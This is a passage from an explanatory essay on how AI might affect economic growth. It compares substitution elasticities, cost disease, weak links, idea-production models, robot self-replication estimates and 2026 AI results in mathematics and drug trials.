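| Cognitive input (C) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

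Cognition (C) and physical input (P) work here like the two stages of a job. Suppose a carpenter spends half an hour planning each chair and half an hour building it. If planning becomes a thousand times as fast, each chair still takes slightly more than half an hour, so the carpenter makes just under twice as many chairs. Likewise, more cognition can't raise output past 2 while P stays fixed at 1. If P doubles while C is 1,000, output rises from just under 2 to just under 4.

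When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = C^0.5 × P^0.5, a Cobb–Douglas function. Output then has no ceiling, but cognitive input has to rise a hundredfold to raise output tenfold.

When σ is 2, the formula gives an output of 250 with C at 1,000 and no physical inputs at all (P at zero). A whole economy can't run this way, since people need food and computers need electricity. So σ can't be above 1 at every level of scarcity, although it might be above 1 over a more limited range.

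### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when some industries improve much faster than others. Suppose 100 workers can each make one shirt or give one haircut a day, and people always want equal numbers of both, so 50 workers make shirts and 50 cut hair. Then a machine lets each shirtmaker produce ten shirts a day. Nine shirtmakers are now enough, the other 91 workers cut hair, and output of each rises by 82 percent, from 50 to about 91. If shirtmaking improves tenfold again, one shirtmaker and 99 barbers produce about 99 of each, an increase of only 9 percent.

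Suppose shirts become so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on haircuts. Economists call this "cost disease" because the industry that doesn't improve takes up a growing share of spending. Further growth then depends almost entirely on barbers becoming more productive.

Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* gives farming as a historical example. Agriculture made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but it now produces only 1 or 2 percent of American GDP. British textiles, by contrast, grew as a share of the economy during the Industrial Revolution as machines made them cheaper. But Britain could export its cloth, and the world as a whole has no export market.

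Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to AI. In their model, GDP depends on a large number of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. People do each task until it is automated, and then machines do it. As automation spreads, machines do more of the tasks, which raises their share of income, but the price of those tasks falls, which lowers it.

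In one version, people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and about two thirds of income still goes to workers even when they have hardly any tasks left. Growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". However, Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about automation to predict which of the two effects will be stronger.

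### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the 1986 *Challenger* accident to illustrate "weak links", tasks that can hold back everything else. The space shuttle broke up shortly after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that people now have roughly 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers had in the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive".

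Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives 2, the same ceiling as before. Other values give very different results:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
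|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| A broader share (60%) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and they treat half of labour income, or a third of GDP, as payment for cognitive work. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by slightly less than 20 percent. The share may be too low, because it leaves out the cognition in physical jobs such as operating a crane. If all cognition accounted for 60 percent of GDP, the gain would be nearly 50 percent.

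The calculation also keeps workers where they are. If AI did all the accounts, some accountants would become builders or nurses, which would increase P. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines that people still have to do one task in 20. Everyone who used to do the other 19 could help with that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The formula, which lets nobody move, gives only 3.6-fold for the same 95 percent of tasks when σ is 0.3. The 20-fold figure is too optimistic if most accountants make poor nurses, but some of them would certainly move. (Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their fuller model.)

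Their best evidence for a low σ is what firms pay for computing. If σ were above 1, an input that became much cheaper would take up a growing share of income. Computer chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. These figures come from 2024 statistics, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI. They also cover machines that could do only some kinds of thinking, and an input that replaces accountants and engineers may substitute for other things more easily than one that only calculates and stores data.

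Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast. On this account, growth came mainly from using machines for more tasks. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated by which year. If firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the evidence no longer shows that machines improved much faster.

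Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Large gains therefore have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the remaining tasks, though the delay doesn't necessarily make the gains small.

### Why more intelligence might stop helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, explain the ceiling using effectors, a term from neuroscience and robotics for things that physically change the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence helps people use effectors well. If an excavator can move at most 100 tonnes of earth an hour and an average driver moves 60, a perfect driver would move two thirds more, but more intelligence could not raise output any further.

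Kording and Marinescu use the production function above, with an intelligence sector in place of C and a physical sector in place of P. The physical sector includes some highly skilled work that requires someone to be present, such as surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching in a classroom. They cite the school closures of the pandemic, when American districts that relied on online lessons did significantly worse than others, even though the teaching materials were still available.

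They also offer evidence that intelligence already has diminishing returns. The very highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people who earn a little less. The psychologist Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, begun in the 1920s, rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their IQs were too low. This is weak evidence about AI because, as Yudkowsky said of IQ and pay, it only compares people with other people. It also concerns personal success rather than benefit to the economy, and an engineer whose design saves a country a million tonnes of steel may earn no more than a colleague whose design doesn't.

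The record of information technology, which Vinding also cited, is more relevant. According to studies that Kording and Marinescu cite, computers and software added at most about 1 percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power was doubling roughly every two years. This fits a σ below 1, but it would also fit a higher σ if computers accounted for only a small part of cognition.

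Kording and Marinescu expect physical inputs to stay scarce because robots have become cheaper so slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price of a given AI task halves about every six months, so it falls by the same proportion in about 14 months. However, a robot's price isn't a good measure of its usefulness, because a robot that gained the ability to see and plan would be worth much more to a builder even if it cost the same.

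### Estimates of σ

Nobody has measured σ between cognition and physical inputs directly, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. Researchers borrow estimates for other pairs of inputs, and these differ enough to support almost any forecast:

| What the estimate compares | σ |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour, from a review of many studies | 0.3 |
| Capital and labour, from a 2025 study | 0.4 to 0.5 |
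| Capital and labour in US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Food and other goods | About 0.5 |
| Skilled and unskilled labour | Mostly 1 to 3, perhaps really about 4 |
| Remote and other work, from pandemic data | 12.9 |

Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between intelligence and physical inputs at 0.6, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is mostly physical and labour mostly supplies intelligence. The match is rough, since capital includes computers and labour includes lifting. Jones and Tonetti instead treat capital-labour estimates as an upper limit on σ between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use them for more tasks, which makes machines and workers appear more substitutable than the tasks themselves are.

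The higher estimates come from Epoch AI, which asks what would happen if AI did all work that people can do remotely. Its figure for substitution between skilled and unskilled labour comes from a review of 682 estimates in 72 studies. The reviewers found signs that researchers were less likely to publish high estimates, and correcting for this gave a figure of about 4. But graduates and school-leavers can both do mental and physical work, so the fact that one can often replace the other doesn't show that thinking can replace physical inputs such as bricks.

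The pandemic figure is based on 2020, when about a third of American workers began working from home. GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. The argument is that GDP would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work.

This is also a poor test. The jobs that moved home were mostly the easiest to move, and an accountant working at home did the same thinking as before. Physical work such as bricklaying couldn't be done remotely. Government payments also supported spending. Epoch AI itself suggests another explanation, that a lot of office work never needed an office, and warns readers not to take the 12.9 figure too seriously.

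All these estimates come from fairly small changes, whereas the forecasts involve multiplying cognitive input by hundreds or thousands. Over such a large increase, σ can fall. If thinking becomes cheap, people may at first buy more films and software and fewer physical goods, so σ looks high. But once they have all the films they want, they will spend any extra money on things like houses, and builders can't replace much of a house with thinking. The constant-elasticity formula can't show this change because it assumes that σ stays the same.

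Companies can already hire cheap remote workers in poor countries, but such work is only a small part of the economy. Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, once took this as a sign that cheap artificial workers wouldn't be enormously valuable. Cunningham now thinks the difference is one of quality, because many people are paid very well to work over the internet (*Taking AGI Literally*, draft essay, April 2026).

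### When machines can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo reaches a very different conclusion without needing a high σ. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Computers would do physical work by controlling machines.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is work that an economy needs more and more of to keep growing, or whose value otherwise rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. People may value supplementary work, such as live theatre, but it doesn't hold back growth if the amount stays the same.

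Computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If they did all the design in an economy and people did all the building, growth in computing power would produce more and more designs but no more buildings. Another design would become almost worthless, so some of the computing power would be more valuable in building, even if computers were much worse at building than at design.

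Suppose every house needs one unit of design and one of building. A computer needs 1 unit of computing power for the design and 9 for the building. There are also 100 builders, who can each build one house. If computers can only design, the economy can never produce more than 100 houses. Once they can also build, the limit disappears:

Houses = (computing power + 9 × 100) ÷ 10

With 10,000 units of computing power the economy produces 1,090 houses, and with 100,000 it produces 10,090. Computing power and human work now add together, and output becomes almost proportional to computing power. Each builder still saves 9 units of computing power, but the builders' share of output becomes negligible as computing power grows.

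Design can't replace any of the building work in this example, so σ is zero, lower than in any of the estimates. But a low σ matters only if some essential input stays scarce, and here computing power supplies both design and building.

The answer therefore depends heavily on what "computing power" includes. Restrepo sometimes treats it as a bundle of computing and energy, but building houses also takes robots, land and timber. If the supply of chips doubles but the supply of timber doesn't, scarce timber again limits how much the economy can grow. Restrepo considers other scarce resources mainly in connection with wages, and expects AGI to help expand supplies of land and energy. That expectation may be right, but it needs a separate argument.

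AGI and growth remain separate in this model, even with about the largest spillovers one could assume. The machines' abilities stop improving once they can do every job and the computing power each job requires has reached its final level, but the economy keeps growing because people add more computers.

Cunningham makes a related argument with simpler arithmetic. AGI here means a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work through a robot. Suppose the United States has 100 million such machines and the number doubles every year. With σ at 1 and a weight of two thirds on labour, the standard formula is:

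GDP = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Cunningham says that doubling labour each year would raise GDP by a third a year, even before capital grew. The formula gives about 59 percent. But total labour wouldn't double at first, because the United States also has about 170 million human workers. Going from 100 million to 200 million machines would raise total labour by 37 percent and GDP by about 23 percent. Annual GDP growth would climb towards 59 percent as machines increasingly outnumbered people.

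Cunningham expects capital to grow as well, so that GDP soon doubles roughly every year. This is harder to believe, because investing a fifth of output can double the capital stock in a year only if all the buildings and machines together are worth a fifth of a year's output. Today they are worth about two and a half years' output. The formula allows that ratio to fall to a fifth when σ is 1, because workers can then make up for almost any shortage of buildings and machines, but not when σ is 0.5.

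A blog post from 2023, Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, makes a similar objection. It points to Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers makes each extra worker worth little to employers. (Migrants' weak legal position probably explains some of their poor conditions too.)

Some economists warn about bottlenecks. Cunningham replies that if AI can do everything workers do, any task that still needs a person shows that AGI hasn't arrived. This is true under Cunningham's definition, but it applies only to labour bottlenecks. A shortage of copper or land can hold back an economy even when machines do all the work, and Cunningham accepts that such fixed inputs would eventually limit growth.

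### Robots that build more robots

Binder argues that AGI would make physical inputs much less scarce. Doing all remote work requires skills such as spatial reasoning and real-time control, so an AI capable of it could also operate robots. Robot bodies are often good enough already; people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s.

The cost of robots wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour, it would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in about six weeks. This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and the AI itself, but the robot would still be a bargain if it took a year to pay for itself.

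Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow using the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Growth is slow now partly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. If factories could also make robots to work in them, owners could put nearly all the output into more factories and robots.

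Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Even with construction time included, output would double in well under two years, and making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

The estimate is for an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

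The essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. It estimates that workers could become twice as productive, better management could triple what organisations produce, and the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The essay acknowledges that the size of these gains is uncertain, and the figures look optimistic. Better management could triple the average construction firm's output only if most of the firm's time and machinery currently go to waste. For the next stage, in which AI runs the factories, the essay estimates that robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year.

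Robot production is growing much more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average, though this varies widely by type of robot. Humanoid robots depend on high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times what companies make now. At the average growth rate, humanoid production would take about 28 years to rise from around 17,000 a year to 10 million, or about nine years if it doubled every year. Very capable AI would give investors a strong reason to build more gear factories, but building them would still take time.

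Raw materials seem less likely to stop this growth than one might expect. Binder calculates that even large increases in the cost of mining would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, doubling closer to every two years than every year.

Demand could be a more serious limit. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if the owners of machines kept spending all their income on more machines, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse, as in China's empty new cities. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a good answer for the first few doublings of output, if the people who want the goods can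 pay for them. After that, it is harder to say what the extra factories would make, apart from weapons, which Binder expects to be a strong temptation.

Some of this output might also add little to GDP. Binder measures physical quantities because automation would make many goods extremely cheap. A society with a hundred times as much steel would be much better at building bridges, but its GDP might rise far less than a hundredfold if steel became almost worthless and singing lessons cost as much as ever.

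### What the disagreements are about

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. This explanation accounts for some disputes better than others.

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Epoch AI mainly about σ. Both use the same kind of formula and start with almost the same share of work, 34 percent of tasks in one case and 33 percent of GDP in the other. Jones and Tonetti get a gain of less than 20 percent, while Epoch AI gets a doubling of GDP if σ is 0.5 and more than a tenfold increase if σ is 10. Epoch AI also lets half of the displaced workers move to other jobs, which explains part of the difference, but most of the gap between 20 percent and tenfold comes from σ.

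Kording and Marinescu differ from Restrepo mainly over whether AI can do physical work. Kording and Marinescu assume that AI does only disembodied work and that physical inputs stay the same, so output levels off. Restrepo assumes that AI can also do the physical work and that people can keep building the machines it needs, so output can keep growing. Restrepo would also find that output levels off under Kording and Marinescu's assumptions, and they would probably find something like continued growth under Restrepo's.

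Jones and Tonetti get both results from a single model. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth becomes explosive. But if machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, GDP looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years.

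Jones and some of his critics also disagree mainly about timing. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and that automation speeds up invention, growth reaches nearly 10 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives 13 percent for the fastest scenario in a later version, but expects at least 30 percent by then because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Even 13 percent growth would double the economy in less than six years and comfortably pass Nadella's test for AGI.

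## Would faster research speed up every sector?

Better cognition could help almost any sector through research, even where thinking can't directly replace physical inputs. For example, a tuberculosis clinic with one old X-ray machine gains only a limited amount from software that reads the images. But if artificial researchers invented a much cheaper machine, or a breath test that made X-rays unnecessary, the clinic's equipment would no longer hold it back. Every other clinic could use the same invention, because any number of people can use an idea at once. The size of these spillovers depends on the extent to which extra thinking speeds up invention.

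### An equation for new ideas

Economists often describe invention with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy this is usually total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. For a single field it could be the number of transistors on a chip.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
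- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
- β (beta) is how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is above 0, the same effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, because people have already found the easier ideas. Economists call this "fishing out".

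Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, and then research effort rises tenfold and stays there. With β at 3.4, an estimate for the American economy, the result depends on λ as follows:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth just after the increase | 10% a year | 3.2% a year |
| Total improvement by the time growth is back to 1% | 97% | 40% |
| Years until then | 26 | 20 |

The extra growth is temporary in both cases but still valuable. With the original number of researchers, technology would have taken about 265 years to improve by 97 percent.

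For growth to stay constant, research effort has to keep rising:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in several fields. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They measured research effort by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

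The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research, but it is at least 8-fold on every measure tried.

Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity (growth per unit of effort) has fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Medicine shows a similar but less regular pattern. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell by more than 80 percent by 2006.

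"Harder" here means that a given percentage improvement takes more effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth should be the default standard. In 1971, doubling the transistors on a leading chip meant adding a few thousand, but by 2014 it meant adding billions. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But economic growth is also measured as a percentage, so constant percentage growth is a sensible standard here.

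The chip industry suffers much less from this problem than the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy, assuming λ is 1. On these figures, each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistor counts, but less than a third of a doubling of the economy's overall productivity. The same number of artificial researchers could therefore have very different effects in different fields.

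These figures are less certain than they look. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that researchers often don't know what to count as effort. Someone studying chess programs, for example, could count only the people who write the leading ones, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In many cases, none of the available measures of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. So nobody knows λ and β very precisely, though this doesn't mean that research is useless.

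If ideas keep getting harder to find, a single batch of artificial researchers won't raise growth permanently. Doubling research effort once would only provide the increase that usually takes 13 years. But falling research productivity is also a reason to want artificial researchers. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever because the population is limited, while the number of artificial ones could keep doubling for as long as companies can build more computers and write more efficient software.

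### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this supply could grow extremely fast. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5), while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.

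At that rate, if AI contributed one ten-thousandth as much research as people, it would overtake them within three years. Forethought expects AI to match the combined research effort of all humans within two decades, and perhaps within one.

Forethought then uses a version of the idea equation to estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. Even in Forethought's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI has caught up with people, which makes it about 10 million times as large after ten years.

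This comparison depends heavily on how much research work is duplicated (λ). If human research effort would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year, the equation gives a required increase of about 850-fold when λ is 1 and 25,000-fold when λ is 0.5, both far below 10 million. The difficulty of finding new ideas (β) doesn't affect the comparison, because the next century's ideas are equally hard to find whether people or machines look for them.

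A more serious problem is that the calculation treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. Suppose that research effort combines thinking and experiments, with equal weights, in the production function economists use for cognitive and physical inputs. If the number of experiments stays fixed, unlimited thinking only doubles research effort when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, and raises it about fivefold when the elasticity is 0.7. Both increases are far below 600-fold.

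Forethought replies that experimentation would also grow, because people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and eventually robots to work in them. Artificial researchers could also spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining physical limits, Forethought raises the required increase in thinking from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That adjustment is a guess, and it may be larger than necessary if simulations can replace most experiments. If they can't, no amount of thinking would be enough.

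Forethought also points out that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. This may be true of knowledge, but it is less true of people's ability to achieve their goals, since progress in mathematics can't replace a drug that a cancer patient needs.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

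Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much greater intelligence would help with a task and how soon. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. An air force that has run out of planes, he notes, gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence in a similar way:

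- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and ethical rules.
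- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, but he thinks AI will make it possible to work around many of them later. For example, biologists might develop cell experiments that replace some animal experiments. He predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

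This prediction relies on Amodei's view that more than half of the progress in biology comes from a few very important discoveries, perhaps one a year, many of which are new ways to measure or change living things. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of insight caused the delay, a large supply of brilliant researchers would have made the discovery much sooner. Amodei guesses that with such a supply, discoveries of this kind could be at least ten times as frequent.

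The CRISPR example is good but incomplete. Biologists spent part of those 25 years doing experiments to learn what CRISPR does for bacteria, and they couldn't have deduced all of it from existing data. An artificial researcher in 1990 would also have lacked our hindsight. It would have had to pick CRISPR out from thousands of other curiosities, most of which led nowhere, and test the promising ones.

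Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that he can't confidently rule out a way round these delays. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* focuses on how to reduce them, and concludes that even his slower prediction of 5 to 10 years requires much faster experiments and better data. If so, Amodei's prediction depends on improvements in laboratories as well as in AI.

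### Research or ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the focus on research is a mistake. They accept that automating all research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think AI will add much more by doing ordinary work.

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour rose by about 1.9 percent a year. By one estimate, R&D contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth, with half coming from private R&D and half from public. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job, and the spread of existing knowledge.

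Labour matters much more to current output than R&D does. By their estimate, a 1 percent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 percent, about five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, its effect would be only half as large as labour's.

These figures probably understate the importance of invention. Firms invest in new machines partly because somebody has invented better ones. If technology had stood still since 1988, firms would by now have run out of profitable uses for more of the same equipment, so some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to capital also depended on research. They could reply that much of this technology came from people improving products during their ordinary work.

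Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6, such as writing articles and applying for grants, require nothing but abstract reasoning. The others include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and directing studies. They conclude that AI able to do a scientist's whole job could also do most other jobs, so automation will transform ordinary work before it transforms science.

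This argument is weaker for fields such as mathematics, which involve no laboratory work like preparing tissue samples. The list also treats skills such as managing a long project as separate from abstract reasoning, although these skills are also cognitive. An AI that had these skills but no hands could direct human technicians, as senior scientists already do.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to affect other sectors mostly by doing their existing work, with effects visible in many jobs before any great acceleration in science. In Forethought's account, laboratories could make enormous progress while most shops and building sites still looked much the same. In both accounts, the physical economy has to grow before research can reach its full speed, because research needs laboratories that people have to build.

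### What Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers who reviewed the idea equation, debate whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would cause "explosive" growth. They mean growth of at least about 20 percent a year, ten times the average of the past century, for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at about 65 percent, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

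Much of their disagreement is about how many tasks AI will leave to people. Clancy uses a version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's model in which inventing anything requires completing every task. If machines take over half the tasks, and the people who did them move to the other half, inventing something takes half as long, however fast the machines are. If each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks and inventing becomes 1 percent harder, growth stays the same. Clancy thinks the twentieth century was like this.

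Besiroglu replies that AI could raise output 10- or 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. The result depends heavily on whether more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Suppose machines do three quarters of the tasks in unlimited quantities, and all the workers move to the remaining quarter, which then has four times as many people on each task. Output rises fourfold if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and 16-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

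Clancy and Besiroglu also disagree about how quickly machines will take over human work. The speed matters because a 16-fold rise in output over 20 years is growth of about 15 percent a year, while the same rise over a century is less than 3 percent. Past automation didn't speed up growth, so Clancy, like Vinding, doubts that growth will speed up in the future. Besiroglu answers that engineers had to design each earlier machine for a small part of production, whereas developers can improve a general AI system partly by adding computing power.

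The answer also depends on whether researchers can save time by running more experiments at once. Clancy notes that researchers usually learn from one test before planning the next. Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds of rockets at about the same time instead of one a year.

How wasteful this is depends on the problem. Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a new alloy fails, and each test takes a month. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes 10 tests and 10 months. Testing every possible dividing point at once takes only one month, but 1,023 tests. The engineer could also run 31 tests in the first month to narrow the range to 32 settings, then another 31 in the second month to find the answer, for a total of 62 tests. Saving eight months is well worth the 52 extra tests if samples of the alloy are cheap, but it may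 not be if each test is a rocket launch or a trial on sick people.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up, though he doesn't think any single one would prevent explosive growth. For example, crops need time to grow, a new building needs planning permission, and some customers want a human teacher or musician. Besiroglu accepts that regulation might slow AI down a great deal, but thinks the potential profits would create strong pressure to change the rules. He is less worried about scarce materials. He thinks a material is a serious obstacle only if it is vital, has no good substitute even with advanced technology, and is so scarce that people couldn't produce ten times as much of it.

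Above all, Clancy doubts how much anyone can learn by reasoning alone. He doesn't trust economic models to predict a world very different from any that economists have observed, and he suspects that AI will have the same difficulty. He says that if reasoning alone could make such predictions reliable, a machine with far more reasoning power could remake the world. If it can't, the forecasts of explosive growth are less reliable, and the machines less powerful, than they seem.

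### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Pure reasoning should be most powerful in mathematics, which needs almost no equipment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an AI model's new results on ten open problems. The computing used to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for a similar model, not counting the cost of developing the model. The model also wrote the arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

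Two months later OpenAI released 722 papers that presented progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

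OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on about 9 percent of them. A failed attempt in mathematics uses only some computing time, whereas a builder who completed only 9 percent of his houses would soon be bankrupt. Mistakes in mathematics can also do little harm. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because one contained a sign error, which also invalidated a construction that the other two relied on.

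Drug development is very different because new drugs normally go through three phases of human trials before approval. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase 3 confirms this in a larger group. According to the economics publication ProMarket, bringing one drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, most of which is spent on trials, including those of drugs that fail.

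ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules that AI helped discover. Between 80 and 90 percent passed Phase 1 trials, compared with a historical rate of about half. In Phase 2, about 40 percent succeeded, the same rate as for other drugs. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can take safely, but not at predicting which ones will treat a disease effectively.

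Even so, the improvement in Phase 1 would be valuable if it lasted:

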